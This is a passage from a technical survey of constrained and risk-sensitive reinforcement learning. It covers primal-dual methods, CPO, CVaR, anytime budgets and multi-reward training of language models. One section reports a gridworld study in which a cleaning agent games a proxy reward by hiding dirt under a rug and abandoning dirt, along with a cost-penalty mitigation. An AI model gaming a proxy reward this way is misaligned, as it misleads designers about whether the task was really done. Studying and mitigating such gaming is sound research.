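*Last-Iterate Convergent Policy Gradient Primal-Dual Methods for Constrained MDPs* (2023) used both kinds of regularisation and gave the first bounds on how quickly the final policy converges when the algorithm updates the policy and the weight on the cost at the same time. These bounds assume a known environment. *Last-Iterate Guarantees for Online Reinforcement Learning in Structured Constrained MDPs* (Tran, Huynh and colleagues, September 2026) extended the approach to agents that have to explore an unknown environment with too many states to list. Its bounds depend on the complexity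 of the functions that estimate values, not on the number of states.

They also reduced the amount of experience the theory requires. If ε is the permitted error in reward and cost, an earlier analysis of problems with few states needed a number of runs proportional to ε⁻¹⁴, and theirs needs ε⁻⁶. Halving the error takes 64 times as many runs instead of 16,384 times. Most of the improvement comes from fixing the cap on the multiplier, which lets τ shrink in proportion to ε. The earlier proof raised the cap as ε shrank, which forced τ to shrink in proportion to ε². No algorithm can do better than ε⁻², so a large gap remains. In a small simulated problem with 15,000 policy updates, the unregularised algorithm oscillated more than the regularised one. The theory doesn't yet cover policies represented by neural networks.

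Lu and colleagues start from dual descent, which solves the entropy-regularised problem almost completely before each change to the Lagrange multiplier on the cost. This needs about ε⁻² policy updates but is cumbersome. They prove that a single policy update per multiplier change is enough if the first policy is already good, though this method needs about ε⁻³·⁵ updates. They count policy updates with exact evaluations rather than runs of experience, so their figures are not comparable with those of Tran and colleagues. Unlike many earlier proofs, theirs does not assume that the agent might start in any state. They also tested dual descent on a problem with one state and two actions, much like the robot's. It converged to the right policy, while a standard primal-dual algorithm kept oscillating.

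### Keeping each update within the limit

Joshua Achiam and colleagues took a different approach in *Constrained Policy Optimization* (2017), or CPO. Instead of letting a price drift towards the right value, CPO tries to satisfy the limit at every update. For this it has to predict the cost of a new policy from data that the current one collected:

J_c(π′) ≈ J_c(π) + 1/(1 − γ) × E [ (π′(a | s) / π(a | s)) A_c(s, a) ]

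Here π is the current policy and π′ is the new one. The advantage A_c(s, a) is the extra expected cost of taking action a in state s instead of following π. The ratio corrects for how often the new policy would take each action, but the states come from the current policy. As *Cantelli Constrained Policy Optimization* notes, the prediction has the right value and gradient at the current policy, so it is accurate for small policy changes.

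Achiam and colleagues first derived an update with a guarantee, which penalises any departure from the current policy. When γ is close to 1, the penalty is so large that the policy barely changes. CPO replaces the penalty with a trust region, which limits the distance between the old and new policies to δ. This distance is the average Kullback–Leibler divergence between their action probabilities. Within the trust region, CPO picks the policy with the highest predicted reward among those whose predicted cost is within the limit. To find this policy quickly, it treats reward and cost as linear in the policy's parameters and the divergence as quadratic, as *TRC* (2023) explains.

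Suppose the robot takes the fast route 10% of the time and δ is 0.01. The first update raises this to about 14%, and the next two raise it to 19% and 25%. The fourth would raise it above 30%, but the cost constraint stops it at 30%, where it stays.

If the current policy is so far over the limit that no policy in the trust region would satisfy it, CPO ignores the reward and takes the step that reduces the cost fastest. This recovery step lowers the robot's cost from 60% to about 53%, and CPO takes more of them until the trust region contains a policy that satisfies the limit.

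This example assumes that the cost is linear and known exactly. In practice, the cost estimates are noisy and the linear approximation is imperfect, so CPO can still exceed the limit. The theory behind CPO allows violations at each update but bounds their size.

### What later methods improved

Hazra, Dasgupta and Dey (2025), in *Incentivizing Safer Actions in Policy Optimization for Constrained Reinforcement Learning*, list CPO's main weaknesses as approximation errors and heavy computation, since it has to invert a large matrix. Later methods mostly avoid that matrix or try to reduce the oscillation of primal-dual learning:

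| Method | How it handles the cost |
|---|---|
| PID Lagrangian | Also adjusts the price to how fast the cost is changing |
| PCPO and CUP | Improve the policy first, then move it back within the limit |
| FOCOPS | Finds an ideal policy, then fits the network to it |
| IPO | Adds a logarithmic penalty that steepens near the limit |
| P3O | Penalises only the excess over the limit |
| IP3O | Also gives a small bonus for staying under the limit |

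P3O's penalty works where a fixed penalty per complaint fails. With P3O's penalty, the robot maximises 4 + 6p minus a multiple of max(0, p − 0.3). If the multiple is above 6, the best value of p is exactly 30%. This penalty is not a Markov reward, because it depends on the average over many trips.

Hazra and colleagues argue that a penalty which starts abruptly at the limit makes learning unstable there. Their method, IP3O, uses a bonus that grows as the cost falls below the limit but levels off, and a setting called α controls its maximum size. They state that their objective has the same solution as the constrained problem if the penalty factor is at least as large as the optimal multiplier. That claim does not hold in the two-route example. With a penalty factor of 12 and α = 0.1, the robot maximises IP3O's objective by taking the fast route 23% of the time, for a reward of 5.4, because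 the bonus favours keeping the cost some way below the limit.

Experiments on simulated robots compared IP3O with eight other constrained methods, using a cost limit of 25 per run. In the Safety Velocity tasks, a robot should run fast but stay under a speed limit. With α = 0.5, IP3O kept to the cost limit, while FOCOPS and PCPO earned more reward on two of the four robots but exceeded it. In Safety Gymnasium, a robot has 1,000 steps to reach goals or press buttons without touching hazards. PCPO and IPO earned more reward than IP3O but exceeded the cost limit. With α = 0.1, IP3O often exceeded it too, and its total violations were slightly above those of the best method. In a third set of tasks, with α = 1, IP3O had the best safety record but gave up some reward.

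These results don't show that one method is best overall. Hazra and colleagues chose a different α for each set of tasks. In their tests on two robots, lowering α from 0.5 to 0.1 increased both the reward and the violations, so α still acted as a weight between reward and safety even though the limit stayed at 25.

### Staying within the limit while learning

A safe final policy is enough if the agent learns in a simulator. If it learns on real streets, complaints during training count too, and a primal-dual algorithm that starts with λ = 0 will cause many early on because it initially puts no penalty on them.

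The total violation during training depends on whether safe rounds can offset unsafe ones. In the ten-round cycle, the robot went over the limit by 0.7 in three rounds and stayed under it by 0.3 in the other seven, so the total is zero with offsetting and 2.1 without it. Offsetting makes sense for a budget such as energy use, but not for injuries.

Yu, Bae and Lee (2026), in *Learning Infinite-Horizon Average-Reward CMDPs via State Augmentation*, use the first measure for tasks that never end. They limit the long-run average cost, because limiting the discounted cost may not control it. With γ = 0.9, if an agent has no cost for 50 steps and a cost of 1 at every step afterwards, its discounted total is only 0.05, but its long-run average cost is 1. Their algorithm keeps a running total of the violation in the state and penalises further violations more heavily as the total rises. The reward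 function on this augmented state never changes, which avoids the errors that a changing multiplier causes. After T steps, both the total violation and the lost reward are at most proportional to √T, up to logarithmic factors, so the averages per step shrink towards zero. The algorithm has to be given the margin by which the cost can be kept below the limit.

Li and colleagues use the stricter measure, in which safe rounds cannot offset unsafe ones, and allow several objectives. With high probability, their algorithm has no violations during training. It needs to know one policy that is strictly within the limits, and that policy's costs. In each round, the algorithm computes a promising new policy and an upper bound on its cost. It then chooses randomly between the two policies, using the safe one just often enough to keep the average cost within the limit. If the limit is 0.3 complaints,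 the bound for the new policy is 0.5 and the slow route causes none, the robot takes the slow route with probability (0.5 − 0.3)/0.5 = 40%. The average is then at most 0.6 × 0.5 = 0.3. As the robot gathers data, the bound tightens and the robot needs the safe policy less often.

To choose between objectives, the algorithm measures how far each one falls short of the best value any safe policy can achieve for it. The user can reach every trade-off on the Pareto front of safe policies by varying the weights on these shortfalls. A second version explores safely once and can then compute a policy for any weights without collecting more experience.

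If the agent doesn't know the costs of the safe policy, it first has to run that policy many times to measure them. For the two-route robot, with 10,000 runs in total and 95% confidence, the theory allows for about 1,200 measurement runs. If the agent knows no safe policy, it can't avoid violating the limit at times, but the total violation stays below a bound that hardly depends on how long training lasts.

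The algorithm picks either the safe policy or the new one at the start of each run, and its guarantee of "no violations" covers only the average over that choice. In a run where it picks the new policy, the expected cost can exceed the limit. Lu and colleagues criticise mixture policies for the same weakness.

All of these guarantees also assume that the agent can see the full state. Zaccaria, Jordan and colleagues (2026), in *Finite-Time Guarantees for Constrained Reinforcement Learning under Partial Observability*, consider agents that get only partial information, such as a robot with a noisy camera. Their agent treats its last few observations and actions as if they were the state and learns with a primal-dual algorithm. Forgetting older observations changes the estimated costs, so a policy that seems to meet the limit may break it. The designer can compensate by lowering the limit by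 the largest possible error, which is

2(1 − κ)ˡ / (1 − γ)²,

where l is the length of the window and κ measures how quickly old information stops mattering.

The error shrinks exponentially with the window length l, but the number of possible windows grows exponentially. The test environment was a 7 × 7 grid with five kinds of observation and four actions. If κ were 0.5 and γ were 0.9, bringing the error below 0.1 would take a window of 11 steps, with about 10¹⁵ possible contents. The experiments did well with much shorter windows than this worst-case calculation requires. The average violation and the average loss of reward both came close to zero, and closer still with longer windows. Zaccaria and colleagues guarantee only these averages over training, not the safety of the final policy.

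### Limiting the gaming of a proxy reward

A cost limit can also restrain an agent whose reward is only a proxy for what the designer wants. In *Specification Gaming and a Constrained Reinforcement Learning Mitigation in a Cleaning Gridworld*, Osei (2026) tested this with a simulated cleaning robot on a 5 × 5 grid with four patches of dirt and a bin. The true reward is the number of patches the robot delivers to the bin. The proxy reward comes from a sensor that counts cells with no visible dirt, so hiding a patch under a rug earns as much as removing it. The robot also earns proxy reward for dirt it picks up but never delivers.

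Osei's cost is 1 for each patch that the robot covers, plus 1 if it is still carrying dirt at the end. Each patch that disappears from view is covered, delivered or still in the robot's hands, so in every run

gain in proxy reward = true reward + cost.

If the cost were at most K in every run, the true reward could never fall more than K below the gain in proxy reward. This is a stronger guarantee than a limit on the average cost. Osei did not test it, and the experiments used a fixed penalty of 2 per unit of cost.

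| Agent | True reward (out of 4) | Patches covered | Cost |
|---|---|---|---|
| Trained on the proxy only | 0 | 2 | 2 |
| Trained with the penalty | 2 | 0 | 1 |

The penalty seems to have stopped the robot from hiding dirt. Osei also describes the trained policy as free of abandonment, but it had a cost of 1 with no covered patches, which means the robot finished the run still holding dirt. The penalised agent also had 800 training runs, compared with 500 for the unpenalised agent, and half of each training batch came from 20 demonstrations of honest cleaning. In an earlier version, the demonstrations were gradually overwritten in memory, and the true reward fell back towards the unpenalised agent's. The demonstrations may therefore explain much of the improvement. Both agents trained and ran on a single layout.

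### Who chooses the cost and the limit?

Osei could write an exact cost because the environment allowed only two ways to cheat, and both were known. Marklund and colleagues' power-grid agent could cheat in far too many ways to list. This supports a general objection to constrained methods. The designer still has to decide what counts as a cost and how much of it is acceptable, which may be no easier than choosing a good reward.

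Paternain and colleagues reply that limits are often much simpler to specify than weights, because the effect of a weight on behaviour is hard to predict. In the two-route example, suppose the city has set a penalty of 7 per complaint, which keeps the robot on the slow route. If the reward for the fast route then rises from 10 to 12, the robot switches to it completely, even though the city's view of noise hasn't changed. With a limit of 0.3 complaints instead, the robot takes the fast route 30% of the time both before and after the change. The multiplier also helps the city reconsider its limit, because it shows how much reward a slightly looser one would add.

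The reply addresses the choice between a limit and a weight, but not the choice of cost. A limit on complaints does not protect residents who never complain, and an agent maximising reward may shift the harm to where nobody measures it.

A limit can also be impossible to meet. If every route caused at least 0.5 complaints per trip, the multiplier would keep rising and the robot would end up on the route with the fewest complaints, however little reward it earned there. A designer who wanted a different balance would have to decide how to penalise violations that the robot cannot avoid. Even if the robot can meet the limit, an average may be the wrong thing to limit. An average of 0.3 complaints per trip allows a night with a complaint on every trip if enough quiet nights follow. Preventing such a night requires a limit on the worst cases or on every step.

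## What if limiting the average cost is not enough?

Suppose a steady policy has a cost of 1 in every run, while a risky policy has a cost of 0 in 99% of runs and 80 in the remaining 1%. The risky policy has the lower average cost, 0.8, so it meets every limit on expected cost that the steady policy meets. But its worst 5% of runs have an average cost of 16, since they consist of the 1% with a cost of 80 and another 4% with a cost of 0. If 80 stands for a serious injury, most designers would prefer the steady policy, so they need a criterion that ranks it higher.

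### Measures of risk

The table scores the two policies in five ways. C is the total cost of a run, and lower is better.

| Measure | Formula | Steady policy | Gamble |
|---|---|---|---|
| Average | E[C] | 1 | 0.8 |
| Variance penalty, k = 0.01 | E[C] + k Var(C) | 1 | 1.43 |
| Exponential utility, β = 0.01 | (1/β) ln E[exp(βC)] | 1 | 1.22 |
| Chance of a cost above 10 | Pr(C > 10) | 0 | 1% |
| CVaR, worst 5% | Average of C over the worst 5% of runs | 1 | 16 |

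A variance penalty counts unusually low costs against a policy as much as unusually high ones. This is why it could rank an even chance of 1 or 0 below a sure 0 in the earlier example.

Exponential utility weights large costs disproportionately, and β controls how strongly. Raising β from 0.01 to 0.1 lifts the gamble's score from 1.22 to 34. A practical advantage of this measure is that the agent can ignore costs already incurred, because the exponential of a sum is a product and those costs multiply every option's score by the same factor. Exponential utility still requires its own version of the Bellman equation, because no Markov reward expresses this kind of caution.

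A chance constraint, Pr(C > d) ≤ δ, limits how often the cost exceeds d. With d = 10 and δ = 5%, the gamble passes, and it would still pass if the rare cost were 8,000 instead of 80.

Conditional value at risk (CVaR) accounts for the size of bad outcomes. It equals the ordinary average when the worst fraction α is 100%, and it approaches the worst case as α shrinks. *On the Fundamental Limitations of Dual Static CVaR Decompositions* (2025) shows that CVaR can also be described as the average after an opponent has made it as bad as possible, where the opponent may multiply the probability of any outcome by up to 1/α. With α = 5%, the opponent can raise the gamble's 1% to 20%, which makes the average 20% of 80, or 16. Hau, Delage and colleagues (2023), in *On Dynamic Programming Decompositions of Static Risk Measures in Markov Decision Processes*, note that banking regulators have adopted CVaR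 as a standard.

### Optimising CVaR with a threshold

CVaR depends on which runs are the worst, and that depends on the policy. An auxiliary threshold η gets round this circularity:

CVaR_α(C) = min over η of { η + E[max(C − η, 0)] / α }

For the gamble, the best threshold is 0, and the formula gives 0.8/0.05 = 16. Once η is fixed, the agent only has to minimise the average excess over it. This is an expected scalarised return, so an augmented state solves it. The agent keeps track of b, the threshold minus the cost so far, and works backwards:

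V(s, b) = min over a of E[V(s′, b − c)], with V = max(−b, 0) at the end of the run.

An outer search then finds the best η.

Suppose a delivery robot finds its road closed on one trip in ten. It can then take a detour that adds 4 minutes, or a shortcut that adds 2 minutes nine times in ten and 12 minutes otherwise. Other trips have no delay. With α = 10% and η = 4, the detour has no excess and the formula gives 4. With η = 2, the shortcut has an average excess of 0.01 × 10 = 0.1, and the formula gives 2 + 0.1/0.1 = 3. No threshold gives a value below 3 for either route, so the shortcut is best. The worst tenth of trips are those with the road closed, and the shortcut's delay on them averages 3 minutes.

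The record b matters if delays can also occur earlier in the trip. A robot that reaches the closed road with b = 4 should take the detour, which stays within the threshold. If it arrives with b = 0, every further minute is over the threshold and counts in full, so it should take the shortcut, which has the lower average.

Nicole Bäuerle and Jonathan Ott published this method in 2011. In their version for endless runs, the agent gets no signal until the end, and an algorithm's estimates all converge to zero if it keeps them bounded. Muni, Taboga and colleagues (2026) fix both problems in *Reward Redistribution for CVaR MDPs using a Bellman Operator on L-infinity* by penalizing each step for the excess it adds. They tested the method on a simulated robot that loses 1 point per step and 10 for entering a crater. A single round of training gave policies for every α. When α fell below roughly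 50–60%, the robot began to prefer a longer route with fewer craters. The experiments covered only a small grid, where the algorithm could list every state and 5,000 values of b.

A popular alternative tracks the current risk level α instead of the accumulated cost, which is attractive because α always lies between 0 and 1. Hau and colleagues proved that this method can find the wrong policy, however finely one divides that range. It effectively lets the agent choose its actions after seeing how the opponent has changed the probabilities, but a real agent has to choose first. The method still gives the right CVaR for a fixed policy, which may be why the error persisted for years in several papers.

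*CVaR Deep Optimal Stopping* (2026) proves that an agent needs no extra record if its only decision is when to stop and its single reward depends on the time and state at which it stops.

### When the best plan changes halfway

The shortcut is the best plan by CVaR at the start of the trip. But if the robot reaches the closed road and applies the same 10% criterion to the delays still ahead, the worst tenth of outcomes is now a 12-minute delay on the shortcut, compared with 4 minutes on the detour, so the robot abandons its plan. This reversal is called time inconsistency. It happens even though the options are the same as before, because the comparison no longer includes the trips with an open road.

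With a static risk measure, the agent evaluates the whole run from the start and keeps to its original plan. In a similar example, *Two steps to risk sensitivity* (2021) shows that keeping to the plan amounts to raising α from 10% at the start to 100% after the bad event.

A nested risk measure applies CVaR again at every step. *Catastrophe, Compounding & Consistency in Choice* (2021) writes it as

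CVaR_α[ R₀ + γ CVaR_α[ R₁ + γ CVaR_α[ R₂ + … ] ] ],

where R is the reward at each step and each inner CVaR depends on the state the agent has reached. The robot then plans to take the detour and never changes its mind. It also needs no record of past costs.

The drawback of the nested measure is that its pessimism compounds with each step. It scores the shortcut at 12 minutes, although that delay occurs on only one trip in a hundred. With three such steps, it would treat a one-in-a-thousand outcome as certain. In *Two steps to risk sensitivity*, a nested agent accepts a sure loss of 4 to avoid an extremely remote chance of losing 5.

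*A Time Consistent Formulation of Risk Constrained Stochastic Optimal Control* (2015) calls the behaviour that static measures produce "irrational". Muni and colleagues prefer static measures because they describe the actual tail of the returns, while nested scores are hard to interpret. For a company that judges a year of deliveries at once, the static measure seems right, since the trips with an open road still count. For any policy that no other policy uniformly beats, *Statistical robustness and time consistency in risk averse optimization* (2026) constructs nested risk measures that make it time-consistent, so consistency alone is little evidence that a policy is sensible.

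### Learning the whole distribution of returns

Distributional reinforcement learning estimates the full range of possible returns for each action instead of only their average. A common version stores a list of quantiles, such as the returns that 5%, 15% and 25% of runs fall below. After each step, the agent takes the quantiles of the next state, multiplies them by γ and adds the latest reward. It treats the results as samples of the return and moves each stored quantile towards them. The 5% quantile moves up with weight 0.05 when a sample lies above it and down with weight 0.95 when a sample lies below it, so the moves balance on average when 5% of the samples lie below it.

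The agent can estimate an action's CVaR by averaging the lowest quantiles. But picking the action with the best CVaR in every state made the robot abandon the shortcut. Muni and colleagues cite a 2022 proof by Shiau Hong Lim and Ilyas Malik that methods that choose actions this way optimise neither the static nor the nested measure. Later distributional methods add the accumulated return to the state, as the threshold method does.

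### Limits that hold in every run

Sometimes every run must stay within a limit. If the danger lies in a single moment, such as a loud noise, the designer can limit the maximum cost of any step instead of the sum. Ten steps that cost 1 each have the same sum as one step that costs 10, but their maximum is 1 rather than 10. Such a limit rules out certain actions in each state. A shield is a separate program that enforces such rules by replacing any unsafe action the agent chooses with a safe one. It needs a reliable way to predict which actions are unsafe, including those that are harmless now but leave no safe action later.

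McMahan and Zhu (2023), in *Anytime-Constrained Reinforcement Learning*, study limits on the running total:

Pr(c₁ + … + c_t ≤ B for every step t) = 1

Their example is a car with a fuel tank of size B, where refuelling counts as a negative cost. A route may use little fuel overall and still leave the car stranded between two stations.

Finding the best policy is NP-complete, even with one state and two actions, so no known algorithm solves every case in polynomial time. One special case is the knapsack problem, which is to pack the most valuable set of items under a weight limit. At each step, the agent either takes an item, earning its value and adding its weight, or leaves it. With two or more limits, it is NP-hard even to find a policy that meets them all. Small changes in a limit can also matter a lot, because a 5 kg item fits a limit of 5 kg but not one of 4.99 kg.

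McMahan and Zhu handle many practical cases by adding the running total to the state. Starting from zero, they list every total the agent can reach through actions that cannot exceed the budget, and then apply any ordinary algorithm. If costs are never negative, a budget of 100 euros gives at most 101 totals per state when costs are in whole euros, but there could be a million when costs are in hundredths of a cent. Rounding the costs keeps the number manageable if a small overrun is acceptable. In *Deterministic Policies for Constrained Reinforcement Learning in Polynomial Time* (2024), McMahan later gave a polynomial-time method for finding near-optimal policies.

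Sootla, Cowen-Rivers and colleagues (2022), in *Sauté RL*, use the same idea with neural networks. The state includes the remaining budget z, which starts at d and changes by

z ← (z − c)/γ_c,

where γ_c is the discount factor for costs. Once z falls below zero, the agent pays a large penalty n at every step. All this happens in a wrapper around the environment, so the learning algorithm itself stays the same. In theory n should be infinite. In practice, raising it to 100 reduced violations in one task, but values of 10,000 and more brought some back, probably because of numerical problems.

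On a simulated pendulum, three standard algorithms with this wrapper stayed within the budget, while Lagrangian training and CPO exceeded it in some runs. On a double pendulum, Lagrangian training and CPO met the limit on average by keeping costs low from some starting positions and exceeding the budget from others. Without the record of the budget, the agent in the double pendulum task left part of its budget unused and performed worse. In the harder Safety Gym tasks, a few runs still went over the budget.

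Testing cannot show that the pendulum policies are safe with probability one, as Sootla and colleagues describe them. They evaluated five trained policies on 100 runs each, and even 500 runs without a violation are compatible with a failure rate of about 0.6%. The method also does not prevent violations during training. A follow-up, *Effects of Safety State Augmentation on Safe Exploration* (2022), adjusts the starting budget during training to reduce these violations.

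### Limits on the cost still to come

An anytime constraint looks at the cost so far. In November 2026, Gan and Mandal (2026), in *Subprocess-Constrained Markov Decision Processes*, proposed limiting the expected future cost instead, after every history that can occur. If h is a history that ends in state s, the policy must satisfy

V_c(h) ≤ θ(s),

where V_c(h) is the expected discounted cost from then on and θ(s) is the limit for that state. Under an ordinary limit, a robot could enter a narrow passage full of people, where a collision is likely, as long as it rarely does so. The new constraint would require the risk to be acceptable from inside the passage too.

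The best policy may need to remember earlier states. In the paper's example, a run starts in state 1 or state 2 with equal probability and continues to state 3, where one action brings a reward of 1 and a cost of 1. The cost limit is 0 in state 1 and 1 in states 2 and 3. If the policy depends only on the current state, it can never take the rewarding action, because doing so would break the limit for runs that began in state 1. A policy that remembers the starting state can take the action in the half of runs that began in state 2, for a value of γ/2.

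Planning is easier here when the policy can use memory, although memory usually makes planning harder. Gan and Mandal proved that finding even a nearly optimal policy without memory is NP-hard, while their algorithm finds a nearly optimal one with memory in polynomial time if small violations of the limits are allowed. For each state, the algorithm computes the set of reward and cost combinations that the agent can achieve within the limits. It begins with sets that are too large and removes unachievable combinations until nothing changes. The agent then carries a target combination and splits it into new targets for the possible next states, much as Dima and colleagues' agent passes on its aspirations.

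The method still requires a lot of computation. With γ = 0.9 and a tolerance of 0.1 for both reward and violations, the theoretical version checks about 16 million grid points per state, and this count grows exponentially with the number of costs. A faster version, which looks only for the corners of each set, converged after 37 iterations on a problem with 4 states and 5 actions. Both versions require known transition probabilities.

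The constraint also limits an average, so whether it allows the gamble depends on how the cost of 80 arises. If the agent first enters a state from which that cost will follow, the constraint rules out the gamble. If the cost comes in a single step, with no such state before it, its expected value is only 0.8 and the constraint allows the gamble.

### Objectives that depend on the whole pattern of visits

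Some goals concern how a policy divides its time among states. A robot that explores a building should visit all the rooms, and one that imitates a person should visit the same places as often as the person does. General utility reinforcement learning covers such goals by letting the agent maximise any function f(μ) of the occupancy measure μ. If f is concave, or if the agent minimises a convex f, researchers also call the problem convex reinforcement learning. Expected return is the special case in which f is linear.

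Suppose a robot spends a share x of its time in room A and the rest in room B, and f is the entropy, −x ln x − (1 − x) ln(1 − x), which is highest at x = 0.5. An ordinary Bellman update needs a fixed reward for being in each room, but with entropy, the value of another minute in A depends on the robot's total share of time there. No fixed reward makes an even split the only best choice, just as no fixed penalty for noise complaints made the right mixture of routes the only best choice.

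The solution is to replace f with a linear approximation at the current policy. The reward for each state and action becomes

r(s, a) = ∂f(μ)/∂μ(s, a),

and ordinary methods work until the policy has changed enough to require a new reward. If the robot currently spends 80% of its time in A, the reward is −0.78 in A and 0.61 in B, so it should spend more time in B. It must change gradually, since a robot that fully optimised this reward would move to B for good and then face the opposite problem.

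This framework does not automatically include CVaR. In the earlier example, an agent receives 0 or 1 at random and then adds 0 or 1. If its state does not record the first amount, a policy that always repeats that amount has the same occupancy measure as one that always adds the other amount. Yet the first policy gives totals of 0 or 2, while the second always gives 1. For the occupancy measure to distinguish them, the state has to include the running total.

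*Robust General Utility for Reinforcement Learning* (Liu, Wu and colleagues, August 2026) added protection against a wrongly specified utility f. For instance, a traffic controller might train on average speed when the city cares about commuting time. The agent looks for the policy whose worst result across a chosen set of utilities is as good as possible. Constrained learning is a special case, in which choosing the worst utility means choosing the Lagrange multipliers. One algorithm alternates between finding a utility under which the policy does badly and improving the policy for that utility. A second keeps each update close to the previous solution, for sets where this alternation could cycle.

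Both algorithms provably approach a policy that small changes no longer improve, though it may not be the best policy. Experiments on a small language model and a synthetic problem show that training stabilizes, but they do not test whether the resulting policies perform better when the utility changes.

### What caution costs

Rare events provide little data. In 100 test runs, the gamble has a 37% chance of never incurring a cost. *Near-Minimax-Optimal Risk-Sensitive Reinforcement Learning with CVaR* (Wang, Kallus and Sun, 2023) proves that, in the hardest cases, the number of runs an agent needs to reach a given accuracy grows at least in proportion to 1/α. Focusing on the worst 5% (α = 0.05) can therefore take 20 times as much experience as optimising the average. The paper's algorithm achieves this rate if returns vary continuously. Otherwise, its guarantee requires runs in proportion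 to 1/α², or 400 times as many as optimising the average.

Policy gradient methods for CVaR also have a problem called "blindness to success", which Muni and colleagues mention. These methods learn only from the worst runs, so if a run goes well because the agent discovered a better strategy, they discard that run.

A limit that must hold in every run can also be impossible to satisfy. If every route carries at least a one-in-a-million chance of a serious accident, every policy violates the limit, and the limit doesn't distinguish the safest route from the others. With a finite penalty n for violations, as in Sauté RL, the agent can still choose a route. But n then determines how strongly the agent avoids violations, so the designer must again choose a weight.

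## How are several rewards and limits combined when training language models?

A language model writes an answer one token (a word or part of a word) at a time. As a reinforcement learning agent, it is a policy whose state is the prompt plus the tokens so far, and whose actions are the possible next tokens. The reward usually arrives only when the answer is complete. For mathematics or code, a program can check the answer. For most other requests, developers train a reward model, a second network that predicts which answers people prefer. If it gives answer y the score R(y), the predicted chance that a person prefers y to y′ is

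1 / (1 + exp[R(y′) − R(y)]),

so an answer that scores 1 point higher should win about 73% of comparisons. Training then raises the average score, usually with a penalty for moving too far from the original model. With a reward model of this kind, the procedure is called reinforcement learning from human feedback (RLHF).

Developers usually want an answer to be correct, to follow a format that other software can read, and to be short enough to be cheap. Helpfulness and harmlessness conflict most when the request is dangerous. *Safe RLHF* (Dai, Pan and colleagues, 2023) gives the example of a user who asks how to become a serial killer, where a detailed reply is more helpful than a refusal but also more harmful.

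### What happens when the rewards are added up

Most recent work uses group relative policy optimisation (GRPO). As Shen, Luo and colleagues (2026), in *A First-Principles Derivation of LLM Policy Optimization*, explain, GRPO saves memory by doing without the critic that PPO needs and comparing several answers to the same prompt instead. The normalised score of answer j is

A_j = (r_j − mean of the group) / (standard deviation of the group),

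and training makes answers with positive scores more likely. If there are several rewards, developers usually add them up first and normalise the total.

Liu, Dong and colleagues (2026), in *GDPO*, show that this loses information. Suppose the model writes two answers and each can earn one point for correctness and one for format. If the totals are 0 and 1, the normalised scores are −0.71 and 0.71. If the totals are 0 and 2, the scores are exactly the same, although the second answer now satisfies both requirements instead of one. Their method, GDPO, normalises each reward separately and then adds up the results:

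| Totals of the two answers | GRPO | GRPO without the division | GDPO |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 and 1 | −0.71 and 0.71 | −0.5 and 0.5 | −0.71 and 0.71 |
| 0 and 2 | −0.71 and 0.71 | −1 and 1 | −1.41 and 1.41 |

A last step rescales the sums over the whole training batch, so that they do not grow with the number of rewards.

Liu and colleagues also say that GDPO can separate three answers with equal totals, for example when the first reward is 1, 1 and 0 and the second is 0, 0 and 1. This is wrong if the two rewards have equal weight. The second reward is 1 minus the first for each answer, so their normalised scores cancel and every sum is zero, as under GRPO.

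Skipping the division by the standard deviation also separates the two cases in the table. Liu and colleagues report that DeepSeek did this when training its V3.2 model, though to remove a bias related to question difficulty. Dai and colleagues mention an older model, Meta's Llama 2, whose developers had to set the balance between rewards by hand.

### How much GDPO helps

Liu and colleagues at NVIDIA first trained small models to call external tools, with one reward for the right call and another for the right format. On a model with 1.5 billion parameters, GDPO reached an average accuracy of 32.8% and used the correct format in 80.7% of answers, compared with 30.2% and 76.3% for GRPO. GRPO without the division reached 29.3% accuracy but never produced the correct format. These are averages over five training runs. On a model twice the size, GDPO's lead over GRPO shrank to 1.7 percentage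 points in accuracy and 0.6 in format.

They then trained three models on competition mathematics, giving one point for a correct answer and one for staying within 4,000 tokens. The table shows accuracy on AIME, the hardest of five test sets, with the share of answers over the length limit in brackets.

| Model | Before training | GRPO | GDPO |
|---|---|---|---|
| DeepSeek-R1-1.5B | 29.8% (91.5%) | 23.1% (10.8%) | 29.4% (6.5%) |
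| DeepSeek-R1-7B | 55.4% (85.6%) | 50.2% (2.1%) | 53.1% (0.2%) |
| Qwen3-4B | 63.7% (71.3%) | 54.6% (2.5%) | 56.9% (0.1%) |

GDPO produced fewer overlong answers than GRPO in all 15 comparisons of three models on five test sets. It was more accurate in ten, equally accurate in one and less accurate in four, so it does not outperform GRPO everywhere, contrary to Liu and colleagues' claim. On AIME, both methods left every model less accurate than before training.

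The models lost accuracy because it is easier to learn to write short answers than to solve mathematics problems. On the smallest model, both methods earned nearly the full length reward within about 100 training steps, while correctness fell. Reducing the length reward's influence required a large cut in its weight. On the 7B model, lowering the weight from 1 to 0.5 hardly changed the share of overlong answers, and only a weight of 0.25 had a clear effect.

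Gating, which gives an answer the length point only if it is also correct, worked better. With GDPO, it raised the 7B model's accuracy on AIME from 53.1% to 57.7%, above the model's original 55.4%. The share of overlong answers also rose, from 0.2% to 12.3%. With GRPO, accuracy rose only to 53.3%, and 29.2% of answers were too long.

### Changing weights, comparing pairs and separating gradients

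GDPO gives each reward the same influence, even if the model has almost mastered one of them and the remaining differences in that reward are mostly noise. *SAW* (He, Bi and colleagues, 2026) therefore adjusts the weights during training, setting each in proportion to the reward's standard deviation divided by its mean. For a pass-or-fail reward, this ratio is 1 when half of the answers pass and about 0.1 when 99% pass, so the reward's influence shrinks as the model learns to pass.

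The changing weights produced small gains on a newer version of the tool-calling test, raising GDPO's accuracy from 33.8% to 34.0% on the 1.5B model and from 35.6% to 36.6% on the 3B model. Plain GRPO reached 36.3% on the 3B model, higher than plain GDPO, so GDPO's advantage in this kind of task is not reliable.

Another method, GD²PO, discards an answer if it is above the group's average on one reward and below it on another. Xu, Chen and colleagues (2026), in *GPDPO*, found that this filter discards good answers. With two rewards, 23% of the discarded answers matched the structure of the correct tool calls exactly, and 88% Pareto-dominated another answer in the group or were dominated by one. GPDPO keeps the filter but adds a training signal that, when one answer dominates another, makes the better one more likely relative to the worse one. These comparisons do not depend on the group's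 average, which varies with the answers sampled. In groups of four, replacing the other three answers changed the filter's decision in 9% of cases with two rewards and 16% with three.

Fang, Zhao and colleagues (2026), in *ORPG*, keep the rewards separate for longer, computing a full gradient for each. If the gradients conflict, they remove the part of each that opposes the other. With the copper and zinc gradients from the earlier example, (1, 0) and (−2, 1), this gives (0.2, 0.4) and (0, 1). Their sum, (0.2, 1.4), improves both objectives, whereas the plain sum made copper worse. When the gradients agree but one is much larger, ORPG makes their sizes more equal. For instance, it moves a ratio of 9 to 1 part of the way towards 3 to 1, and moves it further when the directions agree more closely.

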